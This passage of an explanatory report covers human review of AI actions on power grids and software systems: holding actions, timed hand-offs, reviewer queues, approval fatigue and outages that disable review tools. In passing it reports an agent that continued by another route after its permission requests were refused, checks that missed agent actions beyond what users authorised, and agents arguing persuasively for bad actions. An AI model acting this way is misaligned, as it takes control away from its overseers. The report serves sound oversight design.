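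Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working for each stage. The day before, the operator and the AI would look for a plan that works under several forecasts, without committing to it. During the day, they would prepare a series of steps to take as the forecast becomes more certain, and the software would warn the operator when conditions moved outside the plan's limits. If a line failed unexpectedly, the operator would start from the existing plans and restrict the AI's search to one region and less than five minutes of computing. This seems a sensible way to use an uncertain warning, because the operator does the slow thinking early and has less to check later. The researchers have not yet timed operators using the proposed design.

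The project has continued the competition's work on alarms. Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026) presents an open-source assistant that can predict when an agent will fail and how uncertain its forecasts are. Integration at RTE is planned for April 2026. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, LF Energy, an open-source foundation, will host the software so that no single organisation owns it. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two rounds of validation. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios for evaluating the assistant, along with simulated cyberattacks and ways to assess operators' workload and trust, but gives no operator results. The most useful result for emergency review would be the share of alarms after which a real operator took over in time.

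### Slowing the failure down

Even a good forecast will miss some failures. A holding action is a limited, reversible step that slows or contains a failure while people decide what to do next. For example, grid operators shed load or isolate a damaged part of the network. Software teams stop installing changes during an outage, or take a service offline to stop it from corrupting data.

A holding action usually has to start before anyone has reviewed the main decision, so software will often carry it out without prior approval. It therefore has to pass the same tests as any other action that runs unreviewed, and it needs limited reach, a way back and a time limit. These are examples of how a designer might set them:

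| Holding action | Limit on reach | Way back | Time limit | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed load | 200 MW, no hospitals | Reconnect a few feeders at a time | 30 minutes, then rotate | Homes and firms without power |
| Separate part of a grid | A boundary chosen beforehand | Match voltage and frequency, then reconnect | Until its local fuel or batteries run low | Customers inside, if local generation falls short |
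| Freeze software changes | Named systems, except for the repair itself | Lift the freeze | 2 hours | Users waiting for other fixes |
| Take a service offline | One service | Restart a tested copy | 1 hour, then a manager decides | Everyone who relies on the service |

Separating part of a grid takes the most preparation. If the separated part needs 400 megawatts but can generate only 300, it must shed 100 megawatts of demand immediately or it will black out. Operators also cannot simply close the switch to reconnect it later, because the two sides will have drifted apart in frequency, and joining them at the wrong moment can damage equipment.

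Load shedding becomes harder to reverse as it goes on. In cold weather, when power returns to houses that have been without it for hours, their heating all comes on at once, and they can draw far more power than they did before the cut. Operators who could have restored the supply in minutes at first may later have to restore it street by street.

The time limit also determines whether the step is worth taking. Suppose cutting off 200 megawatts of demand for 20 minutes might prevent a blackout of 1,500 megawatts lasting ten hours. The cut would withhold about 67 megawatt-hours of electricity and the blackout 15,000, so the cut is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a blackout by at least about half a percentage point. A 12-hour cut would withhold 2,400 megawatt-hours and would have to lower the chance by 16 percentage points.

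That arithmetic treats all electricity as equally important. Losing power for 20 minutes matters little to most households but could be dangerous for someone on a home ventilator. Long outages are dangerous for many more people. In Texas in February 2021, outages that were supposed to rotate left some homes without heat for days in freezing weather.

Paying people beforehand to accept being cut off can make the burden fairer. On 8 January 2021, equipment at a Croatian substation disconnected and the European grid split in two. Automatic schemes cut off about 1,700 megawatts of load from industrial customers in France and Italy who had agreed to this by contract, and operators rejoined the two halves about an hour later. An AI system that needs a holding action could begin by disconnecting customers like these.

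### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-measured example of an action that gains time comes from a financial market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash from trading records and published a joint report that September.

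The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A large investment firm had started a program that sold 75,000 contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price or time. Automated traders bought some of them and quickly sold them on to each other. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27 p.m., the price fell more than 5%. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of that morning's level.

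At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers detected that further sales could set off a chain of automatic sell orders and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The pause met all the requirements for a holding action. It affected one contract, cancelled nothing, and ended by itself. It probably helped, since the price had been falling for minutes and began to rise at that moment. This can't be tested, though, and such a fast fall might have attracted buyers anyway.

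The five-second trading pause was far too short for a person to review anything. If it worked, it did so by interrupting a loop in which sales caused more sales. A similar step on infrastructure might stop a failure from growing and leave people with minutes to decide, but designers should not expect the pause itself to last that long. Power grids also have no equivalent of the buyers who returned, so an overheating line keeps overheating until something reduces its load.

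### Plant that can wait

The nuclear industry largely decides which safety actions can be left to people when it designs a plant. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, first published in 1984, gives criteria for how much time a designer must allow before counting on an operator to perform a safety action. The designer adds up the time operators need to receive a clear signal, diagnose the event and operate the controls, and compares the total with how long the action can safely be delayed. If the total is longer, equipment has to perform the action automatically.

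If the designer allows 1 minute for the alarm, 20 for diagnosis and 1 for each of three switches, the operators would need 24 minutes. The designer could leave the action to them if the plant could go 40 minutes without it, but would have to automate it if the plant could go only 15. The method resembles comparing the time required with the time available, except that engineers use it years before the emergency, when they can still change the plant.

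A simpler rule in German practice is that a reactor should need no manual safety action in the first 30 minutes of an accident. A crew has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of still lacking a correct diagnosis by then, according to Swain and Guttmann's curve. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours after the accidents in its safety analysis, without operators or an outside electricity supply. Water flows by gravity from tanks above the reactor, and the heat escapes through the steel containment vessel.

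This kind of waiting period also protects the plant from hasty decisions. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Within a few more minutes, the operators cut back the flow because they wrongly believed the reactor's cooling system was too full. They would have done better to leave the pumps alone until they understood what was happening.

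A waiting period is reliable only in accidents that its designers considered. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the tsunami flooded both backup generators and batteries, and fuel in the first reactor began to melt within hours.

Utilities can also build waiting time into ordinary infrastructure. If a town uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour and its full tower holds 4,000, an AI system that controls the pumps can stop them for nearly eight hours before taps run dry. The stopped pumps are a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without causing further harm. A reviewer who is unsure about the AI's proposal can refuse it and has hours to find a better one. A power grid stores very little energy in comparison, so batteries and spare line capacity are expensive ways to gain even half an hour, though they may still cost less than a blackout.

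### Passing a decision back and forth

An AI system that can gain time needs a rule for when to do so. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) presents one developed for a setting with much lower stakes, in which software agents rescheduled meetings when somebody was going to be late. A research group at the University of Southern California used these agents from June to December 2000.

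The first version of the meeting agent asked the user what to do and waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then limited the wait to five minutes, after which the agent acted alone. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake when the limit expired. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of moves. It can give the decision to a person for a limited time, take it back, or arrange a delay. In their notation, H(5)A means that a human has five minutes to answer and then the agent decides. D means a delay, which has a drawback of its own but slows the build-up of harm from waiting.

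The value of an answer at time *t* is the quality of the decision minus the cost of having waited until then. If the quality of each side's decision stays constant, the expected value of giving a person *T* minutes and then letting the agent act is

*∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + P(no answer by T) × (Q_A − W(T))*

where *p(t)* describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment, *Q_H* and *Q_A* are the quality of the person's and the agent's decisions, and *W(t)* is the cost of waiting until *t*. The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the last term covers those in which she doesn't.

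Scerri and colleagues concluded from this that the agent should take the decision back once the expected harm from further delay outweighs the advantage of having the person decide. They also found that this point never comes if harm grows at a steady rate and the person is equally likely to answer in any minute, because waiting is then as worthwhile later as it was at the start. On a grid close to collapse, harm grows faster and faster, so the agent should usually take the decision back eventually.

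A delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. In the worked example, delaying helped most when the person had a moderate chance of answering, because someone about to answer doesn't need the extra time and someone who has left the room won't use it. The best number of delays depends on the setting, but the later scheduling agents could use at most three for any meeting.

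Users could also forbid the agent from acting alone in particular situations. A utility would need the same feature for any action that requires prior approval, such as energising a line where a crew may be working.

### One sequence, minute by minute

Suppose an AI system proposes to relieve an overloaded line by switching, and the invented utility's operator has to review it. The line will disconnect at 14:10 and the switching takes two minutes. The utility has authorised a sequence of the form HDHA:

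| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The AI system displays its proposal and the operator starts to review it |
| 14:07 | She has not answered, so the AI disconnects 60 MW of factories that have contracts for this. The line can now last until 14:25 |
| 14:07–14:20 | She continues her review, with the new deadline on her screen |
| 14:20 | She still has not answered, so the AI takes the decision back and starts the switching |
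| 14:22 | The switching is complete and the factories can be reconnected |

For simplicity, we assume here that the review times cover only the decision, not the switching. If her median review time is 6 minutes, she answers before the factories lose power in about 60% of cases, and by 14:20 in 98%. Without the delay, she would have had to answer by 14:08, which she would do in 68% of cases.

The table shows the value of the delay, using the previous section's average costs of 50 units for acting at once, 14.5 for a completed review and 90 for a review that runs out of time with no action taken.

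| Sequence | Average cost |
|---|---|
| AI acts at once (A) | 50 |
| Operator only, until 14:08 (H) | 38 |
| Operator until 14:08, then AI (HA) | 26 |
| Operator, delay, operator, then AI (HDHA) | 15, plus 40% of the cost of one delay |

Disconnecting the factories to gain the delay is therefore worthwhile if it causes less than about 26 units of harm, roughly a quarter of the harm from a missed emergency. If the AI waited until 14:08 to order the cut, it would disconnect them less often but have less time left if the order failed.

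The last step depends on the action. If an operator can reverse the switching within minutes, it may be acceptable for the AI to carry it out alone. If a mistake could kill someone, the sequence should instead end in a safe state, perhaps by disconnecting the line in a controlled way and leaving the factories off. The sequence also relies on the operator knowing which stage she is in. If she approves the switching at 14:20 just as the AI starts it, the control system must make sure it runs only once.

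### When a delay spreads the failure

A delay may make the failure worse, which is a serious objection to this approach. In the model from Scerri and colleagues, a delay carries a fixed penalty and always reduces the time pressure. Postponing a meeting annoys people but does not cause other meetings to collapse, whereas disconnecting part of a network changes conditions across the rest of it.

The objection is easy to add to the arithmetic. If there is a probability *s* that the delay spreads the failure, causing extra harm *S*, the delay is worth buying only when

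*price of the delay + s × S < 26*

If the factories' lost production costs 6 units and a wider failure would cost another 200, the delay is worthwhile as long as it causes the failure to spread less than 10% of the time. If a wider failure would cost 2,000, the limit falls to 1%, and a utility would need about 300 successful independent tests to confirm that the risk is below it.

In the Iberian blackout, load shedding suited to a different fault raised the voltage further. An AI system should therefore not have one standard holding action for every emergency.

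During the flash crash, while the five-second pause was calming the futures market, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Each firm had a good reason to wait for a person, but these firms supplied many of the offers to buy and sell individual shares, and some then reduced their offers or withdrew altogether. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The futures exchange had paused everyone in its market at once, whereas the firms withdrew one by one from markets that were still open. Similarly, if twenty power plants each disconnect so that their own staff can investigate, they may together cause the blackout their operators were trying to avoid.

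People may also act in anticipation of a pause. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in a leading index, and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit within a couple of minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Similarly, electricity customers who expect a power cut may charge batteries and cars beforehand, which adds to the load.

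Not acting can also cause harm. Investigators of the August 2003 blackout concluded that shedding about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected could have prevented the cascade. The blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts. The 1,500-megawatt estimate comes from simulations run with hindsight, but the difference is so large that even a holding action with a substantial chance of failure would have been worth trying.

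The objection therefore rules out only some delaying actions. Before authorising any delaying action, a utility should simulate it under both the expected fault and its opposite, and with neighbouring operators taking the same step at the same time. The AI system should also check whether each action has worked. If the line's load has not fallen within a minute of disconnecting the factories, the operator's screen should go back to showing 14:10 as the deadline.

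## Handling many decisions at once

The operator in the last example had one proposal to review. During a storm, dozens can arrive within a few minutes, and a review process that works on a quiet day may then fail even if everyone acts as they normally do.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

Control room operators had to handle many decisions at once long before they had AI. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several units. Operators spent most of the next five hours trying to keep the catalytic cracker running, which turns heavy oil into petrol. One valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel and could not drain. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons eventually escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

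In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The number of alarms made their response less effective, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The displays also gave them no overview of the process. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing that liquid was entering a vessel and not coming out. Fewer alarms might still not have prevented the explosion, because a valve reading was false and the operators should have shut down a unit earlier.

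Two documents set the usual limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the ten minutes after a major upset, it rates fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2 also sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, with two as the most an operator can manage for long. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, and each operator at Milford Haven had about 125.

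These limits come mostly from industry experience, and they apply to alarms, which an operator can sometimes deal with in seconds. Reviewing a proposal from an AI system takes longer. If each review takes 4 minutes, ten proposals in ten minutes create 40 minutes of work, even though ten alarms in the same period would not count as a flood. A control room that adds an AI system should therefore set a separate, lower limit for proposals.

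### Approving by habit

People who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The largest published test involves Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands were probably harmless. So a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

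Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on.

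Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

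The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and do not claim to have established the cause. They also found that the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They think the code waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting it, but their data do not separate waiting time from inspection time.

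In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, participants said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. An organisation may mistake a tired reviewer's long run of approvals for evidence of trust in its AI system.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can check it. They warn that saturation can last a long time before a serious mistake gets through. They advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the AI and how many planted errors they catch. Nobody has published such figures for a control room, so each operator would have to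 find its own maximum.

### A queue for one reviewer

Some of the effect of a surge is simple arithmetic. In this invented control room, one reviewer needs an average of 4 minutes per request, so she can handle 15 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around the average (technically, if both follow exponential distributions), the average time from request to answer is

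*1 / (reviews she can do per hour − requests per hour)*

in hours. At 10 requests an hour, that is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes: 8 of waiting and 4 of review.

| Requests an hour | Average wait plus review | Answered within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 81% |
| 10 | 12 minutes | 57% |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 39% |
| 14 | 60 minutes | 15% |
| 60 | Keeps growing | Almost none after the first few minutes |

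Waits grow well before the reviewer reaches her limit. At 14 requests an hour she can just keep up, but if several arrive close together, a queue forms and she has almost no spare time to clear it. Requests tend to bunch in an emergency, so real waits would probably be longer than these.

When 60 requests arrive an hour and the reviewer can handle 15, the backlog grows by 45 an hour. If she takes requests in order, one that arrives ten minutes into the surge waits about half an hour. If the rate drops back to 10 an hour after the first hour, she can clear only five of the 45 waiting requests an hour and needs nine hours to catch up, by which time most of the old proposals will be useless.

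A reviewer who receives 60 requests in an hour could keep up by spending one minute on each. The log would show 60 completed reviews and no backlog. This looks better than a long queue but may be more dangerous, because hurried reviewers tend to accept more bad advice. A utility that measures only response time would miss this risk.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies a similar model to several reviewers. It treats review as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. That comparison suits review after the fact, but for prior approval the designer should compare the wait with the time left before a decision would come too late to be useful.

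Faster reviews do not always shorten the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose AI tool saves time on most tasks but occasionally makes a mistake that takes a long time to correct. Suppose that with such a tool, our reviewer spends 2 minutes on each of 98 requests in 100, but 52 minutes on each of the other two because she has to repair the tool's mistakes. Her average falls from 4 minutes to 3. At 10 requests an hour, though, the average wait before a review starts rises from 8 minutes to nearly 10, because every request behind a 52-minute repair has to wait for it to finish. Handing repairs to someone else would avoid this.

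### Reducing the load

One remedy is to group linked actions into a single plan. If eight switching proposals rely on the same spare capacity, the reviewer can check once whether that capacity is enough for all of them. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people review plans more closely. This does not show that they catch more errors, since they may reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

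Grouping actions into one plan makes each mistake more disruptive. If each action has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a plan with eight actions has a 15% chance of containing at least one error, and rejecting the plan also delays the sound actions. Removing only the bad step may make the others unsafe, so the software has to recheck them. The approval should cover an exact list of steps, and any departure from that list should go back to the reviewer.

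An organisation can also approve plans before the emergency. An engineer might study the loss of a particular substation in spring and approve a sequence for restoring supply, with starting conditions, limits and an expiry date. During a storm, the reviewer then checks only that the conditions hold, which might take one minute instead of four. ERCOT's standing procedures for load shedding saved time in a similar way in February 2021. The main drawback is maintenance. A plan becomes wrong when someone rebuilds a line or changes a relay setting, so it should expire after any such change as well as on a fixed date. A hurried reviewer may also pick the closest plan when none of them fits.

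The remaining requests need a better order than first come, first served. Suppose three arrive together, each needing 4 minutes of review. The first has a deadline in 5 minutes, and approving it would prevent 10 units of harm. The others have deadlines in 7 and 8 minutes, and approving them would prevent 100 units each. A reviewer who starts with the earliest deadline has time for only one of the two important requests. If she skips the first request, she can finish both. A workable rule is to remove requests she can no longer finish in time, then look for the combination that would prevent the most harm among those she can review by their deadlines.

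If the estimates of harm are wrong, a dangerous request may be ranked near the bottom of the list and never get a review. The AI system that made the proposals should not be the only source of those estimates. A high-priority label is also useful only if it is used sparingly. Investigators at Milford Haven found that 87% of the alarms were high priority, whereas both alarm documents recommend around 5%.

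Software can remove low-risk requests from the review queue, as Reid and colleagues suggest for actions that are easy to reverse. In the test with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had rejected only 6 of those. A person reviewing commands after the check might therefore add little, although they would see far fewer prompts than the testers did and might read them more carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a weaker result for an earlier version, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It also says the check should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

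On the normal day in the example, adding a second reviewer would cut the average time from request to answer from 12 minutes to 4.5. During the surge, two reviewers would still fall behind by 30 requests an hour, and the control room would need five to bring the average down to about 6 minutes. If the second reviewer is on call and needs 20 minutes to log in and learn what has happened, 15 requests will be waiting by the time they start. Two reviewers may also approve actions that need the same spare capacity, so dividing the work by substation is safer than having each take the next request in the queue.

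A cap limits how many actions the AI may propose or run per period. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing or pausing lower-priority agents, or adding reviewers, once the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses such a cap mathematically, points out that limiting how much a reviewer does per period does not limit the backlog. If 60 requests an hour arrive and the reviewer handles 15, the other 45 must wait, expire or follow a default. If demand keeps growing, the backlog stays bounded only if the system admits an ever smaller share of requests.

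Sending a reviewer fewer requests may make the system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. A software guard chose which of 125 actions by a coding agent to send her. When it sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people, so a utility cannot use these percentages to predict how its own staff would perform. A similar effect is still plausible if reviewers tire quickly and the guard is reasonably good at picking out harmless actions.

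The cap should count repeated attempts. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. In a surge, an agent like that could fill the queue with versions of an action the reviewer has already refused. Anthropic stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A separate cap on actions that run without approval, say five switching operations per substation in ten minutes, would limit the damage if the software keeps repeating a mistake. It could also stop the AI halfway through a good restoration, so the designer has to choose a stopping point that leaves the grid safe.

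These remedies work best together. Suppose 30 of the 60 requests in the surge hour belong to five linked plans that take 6 minutes each to review, 20 match plans approved beforehand and take a minute each, and 10 need the usual 4 minutes. The work falls from 240 minutes to 90, which two reviewers can finish within the hour with some time to spare.

### What the reviewer should see

Reviewers have little time in an emergency, so an approval prompt should make clear what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with some cases involving both. The prompts showed commands but not their effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises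 whatever code the script contains.

A request for review should state the action, its reach, the deadline, the evidence against it and how to undo it. For the fourth line in the opening example, the difference might look like this:

| | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run switching sequence 7 | Close the breaker that connects line 4 to the substation |
| Reach | Local | Adds 300 MW to a substation that supplies 90,000 homes |
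| Deadline | Urgent | Decide by 14:14. Switching takes 6 minutes and the overloaded line disconnects at 14:20 |
| Evidence against | Confidence: 94% | A repair crew is booked on line 4 until 15:00. Last reading from the substation: 13:58 |
| How to undo it | Reversible | Open the same breaker, about 2 minutes. Nobody can undo an injury to the crew |

The better request takes longer to read, but the reviewer knows at once that she must phone the crew.

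Designers are most likely to leave out the evidence against an action. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents rarely acted on such evidence. Software separate from the proposing agent should look for this evidence, because an agent can write a persuasive case for a bad idea. For the same reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated check judges an action. A human reviewer will sometimes need the explanation, but she could see the facts first.

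The instructions for undoing an action should cover the equipment as well as the software. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. An operator who reverses a switching operation may therefore also have to suspend the plan that produced it.

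More detail can slow the reviewer down, so the five items should fit on one screen, with the supporting data available in one click. Reviewers should test the layout in a simulator at surge rates, since a screen that works for one request may be unreadable with twenty.

### When nobody answers

During the surge, the single reviewer reaches only 15 of every 60 requests, so the system's default response determines the outcome of the other 45. The designer has to choose that default beforehand for each kind of action, and the request should show it. Letting the reviewer mark a request as "reading" also helps, because the log can then distinguish requests under review from those nobody has opened.

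When no reviewer can respond in time, the most common recommendation is to do nothing. *SARC* requires the system to treat the action as refused. This is right when a wrong action could kill someone. For example, after a storm, an AI system might propose restoring power to a feeder that supplies 900 homes, but a caller has reported a fallen wire somewhere along it. If no reviewer responds, the feeder should stay off. Because this leaves the homes without power for longer, the request should move up the queue as the outage continues.

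Acting is the better default when delay is dangerous and a mistake would be small and easy to reverse. Suppose voltage is climbing, as it did in Spain between 12:22 and 12:32, and the software proposes connecting one shunt reactor. Generators may start to disconnect if nobody acts, whereas connecting the reactor by mistake would lower the voltage only slightly, and an operator could disconnect it within minutes. If nobody objects before the veto window closes, the software should connect the reactor, then check the voltage before proposing another. Acting on a dozen unanswered proposals at once could pull the voltage too low.

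A holding action makes sense when both acting and waiting could do serious harm. An AI agent might find that a billing database is corrupting customers' records and propose deleting it and restoring last night's copy. Waiting lets the corruption spread, but deleting the database could destroy a day of good records if the agent has misread the problem. If nobody answers within five minutes, the agent could make the database read-only for half an hour. Staff could still look up accounts, but nobody could change them or record a payment. If nobody has answered by then, the database should stay read-only and the request should go to a manager, because neither deleting the database nor reopening it has become safer.

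## Keeping review possible when its tools fail

A request for review can also go unanswered because the outage that prompted it has cut off the reviewer's screens, phone or login. There seems to be no public account of this happening to someone reviewing an AI system's actions on infrastructure, so the evidence here comes from people dealing with conventional software and, in one case, with a faulty file that feeds a machine-learning model.

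### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control room had lost its alarms nearly two hours before the cascade. According to the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the operators. The system had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

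| Time | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Secure | The alarm software stalls and nobody notices |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects briefly | No alarm. A neighbouring utility phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:54 | Secure | The backup server fails, and the system pages IT staff |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
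| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | A minute later, an operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | |

The backup server failed because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there from the main server. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. A check that requires eight screens could then involve nearly eight minutes of waiting, instead of less than half a minute.

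When IT staff restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed every process running. The staff had not told the operators about the failure and did not ask them whether the alarms were working again. Better communication would not have helped at first. The technical analysis *August 14, 2003, Blackout* notes that no routine check covered the alarm software, so IT staff had no sign of trouble with it for at least 40 minutes.

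FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to others. The neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned again at 15:19 to confirm that the Star–South Canton line had disconnected earlier, but a FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. MISO, the regional coordinator, had separate trouble with the software that models the grid. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix an error, then gone to lunch without turning them back on. After that, the model had the wrong status for a line in southern Ohio, and MISO did not get a usable analysis until 15:41.

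The task force simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that the grid could have withstood any one of them until 15:05. FirstEnergy therefore had 51 minutes to discover that its alarms were broken before a major line failed. After that failure, industry rules gave operators at most 30 minutes to restore the N-1 margin, but the next line failed after 26, so even a crew that met the rule could have been too late.

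Cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, but it may already have been too late by about 15:46, when people in several control rooms had begun to realise how bad things were. The task force also modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41. These might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but the modelling indicated that load shedding at that stage would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. FirstEnergy was poorly equipped to shed load quickly. It could disconnect few customers remotely, and its emergency plan, written for generation shortages, relied on sending staff out to operate switches.

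An AI assistant that read only the alarm list would have been as badly informed as the operators. One that read the measurements directly might have noticed the lost lines, but its proposal would have contradicted the reviewer's screen, and she would have had no obvious way to tell which was right.

### Locked out at Facebook and misled at Cloudflare

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost the tools they needed to repair their network. Facebook (2021) explained that a routine maintenance command, meant to assess spare capacity, disconnected all its data centres from one another. A bug in an audit tool kept it from blocking the command. Communications of the ACM quoted a security specialist, Johnny Young, who found it alarming that an audit tool could be a single point of failure.

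A built-in safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, stop advertising themselves to the internet if they cannot reach the data centres. That makes sense when one server has a bad connection, but this time they all lost contact at once, so they all stopped advertising themselves even though they still worked.

Facebook's engineers had lost both their normal access and the separate network meant for emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and then their access to the equipment. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees could not get into their offices or use the company's own security login. The outage lasted six or seven hours.

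ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had two separate outages in late 2025, the second on 5 December. The first, on 18 November, began with a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to score how likely each website visit is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) says that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features, but the new version exceeded the traffic-routing software's limit of 200 and crashed it.

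The outage looked like an attack. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first the new version was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query ran on. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. If an AI system had proposed blocking an attacker during those two hours, its proposal would have seemed quite convincing.

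The same file caused a less visible failure on Cloudflare's older routing software. That software kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots could have turned away real people. Both failures came from the file rather than from poor judgement by the model, so a reviewer needs to know whether a model's inputs arrived intact. The output can look normal even when they did not.

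### Separate power, network and login

A designer can find hidden links between a control system and its review channel by listing what each of the reviewer's tools needs to work, then what those things need, down to the physical equipment, and making the same list for the control system. A failure in anything on both lists can disable the control system and the reviewer's tools at the same time.

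| What the reviewer needs | How an outage can remove it | A separate version |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The control room is on the failed grid | Batteries and a generator with its own fuel |
| Communications | Phones and data use the same carrier | Radio or a satellite phone |
| Login | The login service is on the failed network | A local account with a hardware key |
| News of the outage | The status page requires the failed login | A public page hosted elsewhere and a phone number |

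These links can last for years. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes a September 2020 failure in which customers who could not log in also could not see Microsoft's updates, because the administrators' dashboards required the same login. Sending login codes by email creates a similar problem.

A backup is worth much less if it shares a cause of failure with the original. Reliability engineers often estimate this with the beta-factor model, in which the chance of losing both channels is

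*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

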